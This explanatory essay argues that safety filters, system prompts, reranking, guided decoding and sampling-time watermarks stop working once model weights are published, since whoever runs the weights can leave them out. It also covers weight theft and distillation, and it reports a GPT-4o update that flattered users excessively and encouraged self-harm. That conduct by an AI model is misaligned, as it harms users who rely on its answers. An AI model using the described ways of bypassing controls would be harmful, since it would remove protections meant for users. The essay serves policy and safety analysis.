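# Why Runtime Safety Controls Fail Once Language Model Weights Are Released

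## How a language model is run and where safety can be added

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers by running a model repeatedly, one fragment of text at a time. Companies can make a chatbot safer by changing the model during training or by adding steps to the program that runs it, such as putting instructions before the user's question or checking the question and the answer. These added steps are called runtime safety controls, and they work only when the program running the model includes them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make sure the program does, but people who download a published model can run it with their own program, which may leave the controls out.

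### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A neural network consists of simple processing units, arranged in layers and linked by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. When training ends, the developer has a very long list of numbers, which it can save as a file.

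The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released for download in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller has 20.9 billion weights, takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, so a good laptop can run it.

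Running a language model requires its weights, its architecture (a description of how the layers fit together), and software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Developers who release weights publish the architecture too, and the software is free and widely available. A holder of the model is anyone who runs a usable copy of the weights on hardware they control.

A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of text, often a whole word or part of one. The two gpt-oss models share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

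$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The surrounding program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches a length limit.

The weights determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens for a given text. A few lines of ordinary code, separate from the weights, then use those probabilities to choose a token. Whoever writes that code can make it always pick the most likely token, draw one at random, or rule certain tokens out.

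### One request through a hosted service

Serving means running a model to answer requests, with every step before and after the model's own computation. Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. The table follows the question through a server with all the common controls in place. (Real services pick and choose among them.)

| Step | What the server does | Whose weights it reads |
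|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Puts fixed instructions before the user's text | None; this is ordinary code |
| Input check | Rates the question and blocks it or lets it through | Those of a separate classifier |
| Sampling | Computes next-token probabilities, draws a token, repeats | The main model's for the probabilities; the draw is ordinary code |
| Reranking | Produces several answers and keeps the one that scores best | The main model's for the answers, a scoring model's for the scores |
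| Output filter | Rates the answer and blocks or replaces it if necessary | Those of a separate classifier; some filters also use the main model's internal computations |
| Reply | Sends the text to the user | None; this is ordinary code |

The safety prompt is plain text that the server supplies, but it would do little if training had not taught the model to follow it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by giving priority first to the system message, then to the developer's message, the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and finally the output of tools. The learned tendency to follow the system message is therefore stored in the weights, but the message itself has to come from the server, and if the server leaves it out, the model has no safety prompt to follow.

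The classifiers in the table are often language models themselves, but much smaller. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of input checks, the smallest of which has 0.8 billion weights, small enough for a service to run on every request. It reads the question and outputs a short label. Larger models in the family recheck uncertain or high-risk cases.

Checking an answer is harder, since users expect to see the text while the model is still producing it. Having the classifier write a new label after every token would multiply the computation required. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) avoids this by replacing the written label with a small add-on to the classifier, a grid of 2 by 1,024 numbers that converts the classifier's internal state into a probability that the answer is unsafe. One pass over the question and answer then gives a verdict at every token. The policy text at the top of the classifier's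 input classifies refusals as safe and answers that first refuse but then comply as unsafe.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built such a check for a large commercial service. The classifier reads the question first, then reads the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens as the server samples them, because coded language can look harmless to a filter that sees only the answer. To save money, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, which estimates the probability of harm from a weighted sum of the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token anyway). The probe adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.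 Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the additional computation at about 1%.

These controls can work well, so losing them can remove real protection. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours in total, and nobody found a method that drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the developer was testing its own product, and the test covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

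Even the probe, which depends closely on the main model, has its own learned numbers that are not part of the main model's file. Full classifiers are more obviously separate. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers built on gpt-oss, as separate models that people can run on infrastructure they control. Anyone who has gpt-oss and wants such a filter has to obtain it, load it and connect it.

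In reranking, also known as best-of-n, the server generates several answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. In guided decoding, the server adjusts the next-token probabilities during sampling according to a safety score. Both methods act on the main model's output and leave its weights unchanged.

### What training writes into the weights

Training sets the weights long before the model receives its first request. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, integration into a system, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. Developers add filters at the integration stage, when they also turn the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing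 and web access.

Developers can build safety into the weights at two earlier points, one of which is the choice of pretraining data. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token across a large body of text, trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. If the developer removes text on a dangerous subject beforehand, a practice known as data filtering, the network can't learn from those examples. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

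Safety can also be added during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, and adjust the weights accordingly. If the preferred answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse through deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Safe behaviour learned in post-training is called trained-in alignment. It needs no classifier or safety prompt at the time of use, because the model's next-token probabilities already favour the refusal.

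Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards from these stages as "baked into the model parameters" (its weights) and treat monitoring during use as a second line of defence. When a company serves its own model, the two complement each other, and it may not matter much which one stops a given request.

### API-only, on-device and open-weight deployment

It matters a good deal once somebody else runs the model, so the forms of deployment need defining.

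In an API-only deployment, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Every request passes through the developer's serving program.

In an on-device deployment, the developer ships the weights inside an app or operating system, and the model runs on the user's phone or computer. The developer has not published the weights, but every user has a copy of them on their own device.

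In an open-weight deployment, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each holder then chooses the hardware and the serving program.

People also use "on-device" to describe running an open-weight model on their own laptop. In terms of safeguards, this is an open-weight deployment because the user's control comes from the public download.

"Open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source", although the press and many companies use the terms loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines an open-source model as one whose source code is public. Bengio and colleagues set a stricter standard, noting that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and datasets, and that open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few conditions on users. Meta's Llama models do not meet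 it, because their licences are restrictive and Meta supplies code for running them but not for training them. The gpt-oss models have a permissive licence, but OpenAI still calls them open-weight.

The distinction makes little difference to safety controls, because people can run and change a model without seeing its training text. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treat the release of weights alone as enough for an open release. Hardware is a more serious limit than the lack of training data. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and to train further, which for now keeps casual users from running or modifying the most capable ones.

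### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a dangerous request because it learned the subject in pretraining and then learned in post-training to decline, or because it never learned the subject. The two cases look alike from outside.

When a model refuses a request, the information requested is usually still in its weights. Post-training has shifted the model's probabilities so that it tends to answer certain types of request with the opening words of a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows from those words. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change later. If so, training a model to refuse mostly hides knowledge, and someone who undoes that training regains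 access to it.

Tse and colleagues argue that no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. This is true, but someone with the weights can still try to teach the model the missing subject with new training material. More simply, they can supply the information at the time of use, for instance by connecting the model to a collection of documents. Tse and colleagues accept that data filtering does not stop a model from using what it reads there. Filtering therefore increases the effort needed to obtain a capability but does not rule it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless ranks the curation of training data among the best current methods for keeping a model benign after others have modified it, but leaves open which capabilities it works for.

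A researcher who asks a model a hundred dangerous questions and gets a hundred refusals has measured how the model behaves as released, but has learned very little about what it would answer if it stopped refusing. To find that out, the researcher has to test the model's knowledge separately, or remove the refusals and ask again.

### What the file contains

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes model-based safeguards from scaffolding-based ones. Model-based safeguards are part of the model and cannot easily be separated from it. Scaffolding-based safeguards, such as content filters, are separate tools that a developer may release alongside the model. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b (60.8 GiB) includes the effects of OpenAI's data filter and refusal training, but not the classifiers and account monitoring of OpenAI's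 own services. OpenAI says some developers will have to add their own safeguards to replicate those protections. It called its document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people will build the systems.

Tse and colleagues' account of data filtering implies that it continues to apply after release, as safety training does, although they write at one point that safety training is the only such mitigation. Any other safeguard that a developer announces with an open-weight model can be assessed the same way, by checking whether it is part of the released file or runs on the developer's server.

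## Why whoever runs the model decides which controls apply

A runtime safety control outside a model's weights has an effect only if the program serving the model calls it. Once a developer releases the weights, whoever holds them chooses that program and so decides which of these controls apply, if any.

A filter works only if the program running the model calls it, and anyone who has the weights on their own hardware can choose that program. In an API-only deployment, the developer chooses the program and so decides whether the filter runs.

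Casper and colleagues make the same judgement about input and output filters, which they call "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". They think releasing filters alongside a model can be very valuable, but they leave output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models because they are so easy to disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and the UK AI Security Institute also describe external safeguards as trivial to disable. Several of Casper's co-authors work at the Institute, so the three opinions aren't independent, but this matters little because anyone can check the argument.

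A person who loads downloaded weights into ordinary software has no developer's filter to disable, because the filter isn't there to begin with. The exception is a release whose sample code includes safety steps. Users can avoid those steps by editing the code or running the model with other software, and Bengio and colleagues list removing such code among the things malicious users can do.

### What each control computes and what remains without it

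Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model alone gives the complete answer $y$ to a user's request $x$. This is the product of the model's next-token probabilities for the tokens in $y$, so the weights determine it.

When a server adds a safety prompt $s$ to a request $x$, it draws its answer $y$ from $p(y\mid s,x)$ instead of $p(y\mid x)$. The prompt is a short text separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out and get the model's answer to the request alone.

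The amount of protection lost when a system prompt is removed varies. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares eight families of prompts on 13 models, using the same test requests throughout. It separately measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses in general. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused, with a smaller and less consistent effect on how well they distinguished requests. Without its safety prompt, a model therefore probably recognises dangerous requests about as well as before but is less inclined to refuse them.

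Safety prompts don't always help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports how often small open models with a retrieval tool complied with 296 harmful requests. A standard safety warning lowered the rate from 88.9% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 67.2% to 82.4% for Qwen-2.5-3B.

In reranking, the server draws $n$ answers independently from $p(y\mid x)$ and returns the one with the highest score $r(x,y_k)$:

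$$y_{k^*},\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{1\le k\le n} r(x,y_k)$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work out how often a given answer wins. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ exactly when all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases in which all $n$ draws score strictly lower leaves the probability that $y$ itself wins (assuming that no two answers tie):

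$$p_n(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

For $n=1$ this is $p(y\mid x)$. A holder of the weights who draws one answer and returns it samples from exactly the original model, and saves the computation for the other $n-1$ answers.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Reranking returns a bad answer only if all $n$ draws are bad, which has probability $1/2^n$, or one in 16 with four draws. Reranking can only choose among answers the model already gives, so it can't help when every draw is bad.

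Guided decoding changes the probabilities themselves. Its target is

$$q_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

where $r$ is a safety score, $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a request with only two possible answers: a safe one with score 1, which the model gives 70% of the time, and an unsafe one with score 0, which it gives 30% of the time. With $\beta=3$, the unsafe answer's probability falls to $0.3/(0.3+0.7e^3)$, or about 2%. With $\beta=0$, every exponential equals 1 and the unsafe answer is back at 30%.

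A server can't compute $Z$ in practice because the sum runs over every possible answer, which *Drift* (2025) notes is often intractable. Real systems therefore work one token at a time. They estimate $V$, the probability that the finished answer will be safe given the text so far, and multiply each candidate token's probability by $e^{\beta V}$. This would still mean scoring the whole vocabulary at every step, so the method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the model's few most likely candidates.

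*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential with a threshold. The program draws candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first whose estimated value is at least $c$, or uses the highest-valued candidate if none passes. The share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset and from 76% to 93.5% on another. The same small language model provided the safety labels used to train the value estimator and judged the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect agreement with that judge.

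The value estimator is a three-layer network that the researchers had to train separately. Like Anthropic's probe, it reads the main model's internal state but isn't in the model's file. Einbinder and colleagues would like model providers to publish such classifiers, which would help people who want to use them, but anyone else can still sample from $p$ as usual. Since $r$ can be any score, a holder can also steer a model towards aims other than safety, as *Drift* does with the preferences of individual users.

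For an output filter, let $g(x,y)$ be the classifier's estimate that the answer is unsafe and $\tau$ the cut-off. Then

$$\text{reply}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } g(x,y)<\tau\\ \text{a fixed refusal} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model has already written $y$ by the time the filter rates it. Without the filter, the program simply prints $y$.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety control that the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs on its official service for the open-weight model R1. The service compares each user question with a list of keywords. When a question matches, the service sends the conversation and a page of safety rules to a second large language model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses its verdict to decide whether to retract the answer. The R1 download doesn't include the keyword list, the safety rules or the second model.

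DeepSeek put 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, to R1 with and without this filter, and had GPT-4o judge each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusal training. It did the same for V3.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, jailbreaks |
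|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

R1's weights are the same with and without the filter, so its rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts rises from 4.3% to 85.9% only because the serving program leaves out the filtering step. DeepSeek wrote the questions and ran the test itself, and the filter reached 4.3% by rejecting almost everything. Still, there is little doubt that R1 gives more unsafe answers without the filter, and DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate how unsafe its model is alone. The company warns that locally deployed copies lack the filter and advises developers who build services on the model to add a similar one.

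R1 and V3 also differ a good deal when both run without controls. When a holder omits every control, the only protection left is what training put into the weights, and some models have very little. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports harmful compliance rates on 300 baseline requests ranging from 0.67% for Llama 3.1 8B to 91% for Mistral 7B. In *SafeTune* (2026), which tested very small models with no system prompt, Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful answers to 102 of 137 prompts, while Llama3.2 1B gave few.

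### A worked example

The effect of leaving out several controls at once is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of the harmful requests it receives when it runs bare, and to 10% when it has a safety prompt. The developer's service uses the prompt, draws four answers to each request and passes them to a perfect reranker, which returns a safe answer whenever there is one among the four. An output filter then checks the result and misses 5% of unsafe answers, regardless of the request. (Guided decoding would add another factor without changing the point.)

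If each draw is independent, with the same 10% risk for every request, all four are unsafe with probability $0.1^4=0.0001$. The filter misses one in twenty of these, so the service returns an unsafe answer to

$$0.1^4\times 0.05=0.000005=0.0005\%$$

of harmful requests, or five in a million.

Suppose instead that the model fails on the same requests every time, so that all four draws are unsafe for 10% of requests and safe for the other 90%. The reranker then makes no difference, and the served rate is $0.1\times 0.05=0.5\%$, or 5,000 in a million. In both cases, someone who downloads the weights and omits all three controls gets unsafe answers to 30% of harmful requests, or 300,000 in a million.

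| What the program includes | Draws are independent | The same requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reranker and filter | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| Prompt and reranker | 0.01% | 10% |
| Prompt and filter | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Reranker and filter | 0.0405% | 1.5% |
| None of them | 30% | 30% |

The two columns show the extremes of the service's rate of unsafe answers. If $q(x)$ is the chance that a single answer to request $x$ is unsafe when the model has its safety prompt, the service's rate is 5% of the average of $q(x)^4$ over all requests. An average of fourth powers can't be smaller than the fourth power of the average, and it can't be larger than the average of $q(x)$, because no probability exceeds 1. If $q(x)$ averages 10%, the service's rate is therefore between 0.0005% and 0.5%.

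Real models fall in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, varying the random seed and sampling temperature. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. For most of the rest, the model refused every time. Within each model, requests that drew more compliance tended to have less stable outcomes.

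This is fairly good news for reranking on a hosted service, since many of the unsafe answers seem to come from requests on which the model wavers and another draw might be safe. But the requests differ a lot from one another, so the independent column is still far too optimistic. (Some of Larsen's changes of outcome are also errors by the judging model.)

The drop from 30% to 10% probably overstates how well safety prompts work, since the warning in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* had little effect. A less effective prompt would raise the service's rate but not the holder's. The holder's rate depends only on how the model behaves without any runtime controls, so improving the prompt, the reranker or the filter cannot change it.

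### What this means for spending and for testing

Suppose the developer in the example spends a year on the output filter and cuts its miss rate from 5% to 2.5%. This halves the rate on the developer's own service, which may well be worth the money, but the rate is still 30% for someone who has the weights and won't run the filter. Once the weights are released, runtime controls add no protection against anyone who chooses not to run them, however well they work for the developer's own customers and for other companies that do run them.

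Developers still have good reasons to prefer runtime controls. Einbinder and colleagues point out that training a model to be safer is costly, can reduce its general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes alignment at the time of use as an attractive alternative because it leaves the original model fixed. But if a developer publishes the weights, this is also a drawback, because people who download them get the original model without the improvement.

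The developer can build some of the effect of these controls into the weights. Many training methods try to raise a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution to that problem, which is the guided decoding formula above with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$. A developer could therefore aim for the same probabilities by training the model or by adjusting its output at runtime, but only training would change the weights file. Reranking can be built in similarly. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta trained Llama 2 on the winning answers from best-of-n. In practice, neither route reproduces the target exactly, and training has the drawbacks that Einbinder and colleagues describe. Still, training gives the holder a changed model rather than a separate step they can skip.

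An evaluator who sends harmful requests to the full service in the example will measure a rate between 0.0005% and 0.5%. That rate is correct for the service, but it underestimates the rate for the file by a factor of at least 60 and possibly 60,000.

DeepSeek's results on public safety benchmarks provide a milder, real example. R1's average safety score was 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it. On HarmBench, one of the benchmarks, removing the filter lowered the score from 89.3 to 35.0. Many of R1's failures there involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics on request, so the gap is less serious than it looks. Because DeepSeek published both sets of scores, readers can tell how the downloaded model behaves without the filter. Its scores for other companies' models include any external controls those companies use, so readers can't tell from them how safe the weights alone would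 be if released.

### Watermarks added during sampling

The argument applies to any step of the serving program, including steps that don't stop the model from giving harmful answers. Watermarking, for example, hides a statistical pattern in generated text so that the provider can later recognise the text as its model's output. Most watermarking methods add this pattern during sampling.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) describes the general scheme for watermarking generated text. At each step, the program passes the model's next-token probabilities $p$ through a function $f$ that depends on a secret key $\xi$, then draws the token from $f(p,\xi)$. A detector with the key can test a text for the resulting pattern. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can draw from $p$ directly, which produces text without the watermark.

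Some schemes leave even less of a trace in the model. *SOLO* (2026) explains that they keep the distribution of each answer unchanged and replace only the random numbers used in the draw with numbers that someone with the key can reproduce. One production assistant uses such a scheme, SynthID-Text. The popular serving engine vLLM offers another. If an operator sets up a watermarked deployment, vLLM marks every answer unless the request opts out. The mark therefore depends on a setting in the serving software, and a holder of the weights who runs that software controls the setting.

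Releasing capable open models also makes watermarks on closed services less effective, because the companies that run those services can't stop users from switching. Gloaguen and colleagues note that someone who wants unmarked text can avoid a watermarked API by using an open model of similar quality.

Researchers have responded by building the watermark into the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that a user can leave out an external watermarking step, so the owner trains the watermark into the model before release. Ordinary sampling then produces watermarked text. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) build the watermark into the last layer of the network.

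Building the watermark into the weights stops whoever runs the model from leaving it out, but changing the weights can remove it. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the methods available in early 2025, none survived all the ordinary changes people make to downloaded models, such as compressing them to save memory or training them on a new subject. Most of these changes aren't attacks, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Bakshi and colleagues report, from their own tests on two models, that their mark is harder to remove by further training than earlier ones, but they don't claim it is permanent.

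### Limits of the argument

We can't infer from a holder's ability to omit runtime controls how often people do so, or how much harm follows. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated malicious actors. Skill matters less for runtime controls than for trained-in alignment, because an ordinary download already runs without the developer's filter. Incentive matters a great deal, since someone who uses a bare model to summarise their own email harms nobody, even though they have omitted every control described here.

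People also have innocent reasons for leaving controls out. A control that draws four answers instead of one takes about four times the computation. DeepSeek's filter raised the share of plain questions that R1 rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%, which would annoy many users with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. So even an accurate count of the copies that run without controls would be very weak evidence about misuse.

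Developers still have reason to publish filters with their models. The UK AI Security Institute thinks external safeguards can protect against accidents and against harmful use by unsophisticated people, and that other developers can build these safeguards into products. All of these benefits depend on someone choosing to run the safeguard, or at least not removing it.

The argument also assumes that the holder has a usable copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses encrypting a model's parameters so that people can modify it only with a key from the developer, and describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. If a developer could publish a model that ran only inside a program the developer chose, the holder would no longer decide which controls apply. Such a model would differ from today's open-weight models, which anyone can load into their own software.

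The argument covers only controls outside the weights. A holder who omits all of them still has a model with its refusal training in place, and for Llama 3.1 8B that training kept harmful compliance below 1% on one set of plain requests. Experiments are needed to show whether refusal training lasts once a holder starts to change the weights. Runtime controls don't affect the answer because, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes, guard models that check inputs and outputs remain useful at deployment but can't prevent anyone from altering the model itself.

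## What controls survive in API, on-device and open-weight deployment

The protection runtime controls give depends on who holds the weights, who runs the serving software, who can update or withdraw the model, and who can see how people use it.

| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who runs the serving program | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who sees its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only | The developer | The developer | The developer, for all users at once | The developer |
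| On-device | The vendor and every device | The operating system or app on the user's device | The vendor, once the device installs an update | The user, and the vendor if the software reports back |
| Split between device and server | The user has some layers, the developer the rest | Both | The developer, by changing or withdrawing its layers | The developer sees each call, though not necessarily the text |
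| Open-weight, run by a hosting company | The host and anyone else who downloads them | The host | The host, for its own customers | The host |
| Open-weight, run by the user | The user and anyone else who downloads them | The user | The user | The user |

### What a company can do with a model it hosts

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake for all users at once. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluations found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It could have taken down its own page, but existing copies would have kept working.

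Governments can also use a provider's ability to cut off access. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026 because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide.

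Hosting also lets a company see patterns that don't show up in any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, whom the studio had told they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled. A filter that rates one exchange at a time would have found little to block. Anthropic could look across accounts, and it banned those it linked to the studio. If the studio had run a downloaded model on its own machines, there would have been no accounts to ban. (It already used other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures, so Anthropic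 saw only part of the operation.)

In biology, the same question can come from someone developing a medicine or someone developing a poison. Anthropic concludes from several cases that a classifier can't reliably tell the two apart from the text. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, and to keep enough records to notice misuse. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, someone has to do the vetting, and a person running a model at home has no reason to do it.

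Some companies let customers train a closed model further on their own data through a fine-tuning API. This changes the model's behaviour without giving customers the weights. Casper and colleagues cite research that used such APIs to weaken a model's safety, and they list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. But the changed model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can still filter its answers or delete the model.

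### Keeping the weights secret

All of these powers depend on nobody else obtaining the weights. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the thief can run it with any software. A stolen model could also be more dangerous than one meant for release. A developer preparing a model for download knows that only the safeguards in the weights will remain, and can filter the training data accordingly. If it had expected to serve the model itself, it might have relied on classifiers instead of filtering.

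*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from exploiting software flaws to recruiting employees. It also describes five levels of security, defined by the attackers a developer could expect to keep out. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop organised criminals and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need years, and help from national security agencies, to reach the fifth level. These are expert judgements, and they are hard to test because the best attackers don't disclose what they have achieved.

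The best-known leak of a large language model required little effort. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and copies spread through file sharing. Meta had relied on recipients not to share the files, which is a weak safeguard when anyone who has a file can copy it, and gets weaker with each additional recipient. Meta could refuse further applications after the leak, but this did not affect people who already had the weights.

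### Distillation

Someone can also get around a service's runtime controls without stealing anything, by training a new model on the service's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this technique, distillation, as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

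Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the service returns answer $y$ to request $x$ with all its controls running. The distiller collects answers to a set of requests $D$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a new model to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is lowest when the new model's probabilities $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ equal $q(y\mid x)$ for every request in $D$. In practice a smaller model only gets close.

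The service's controls affect the loss only through the answers in the collection $D$. If the service refused some requests and the distiller keeps those refusals, the new model will learn to refuse similar ones. If $D$ consists of programming tasks, it may contain no refusals. In that case, how the new model treats dangerous requests depends on its earlier training and on whatever its developer adds afterwards. Either way, the new developer runs a separate set of weights with its own serving program, without the original service's safety prompt, filters or account monitoring.

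Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September it was saying that the safeguards do not transfer. It also says that, in its own research, distilled models could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic explains this by saying that general reasoning ability carries over to almost every task. This is plausible, but the report gives no figures for it. A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, since its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and run its own filters.

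Distillation has become a political dispute. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, which Reuters saw, it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its Qwen lab of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Freifeld. In September Anthropic put the number at over 151 million exchanges for May to July and alleged that Alibaba had used the material for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. (The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.)

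The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory named Alibaba, which again did not immediately respond, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said they had no legal basis and that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry had responded to earlier accusations against Moonshot in July by claiming that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson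 Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

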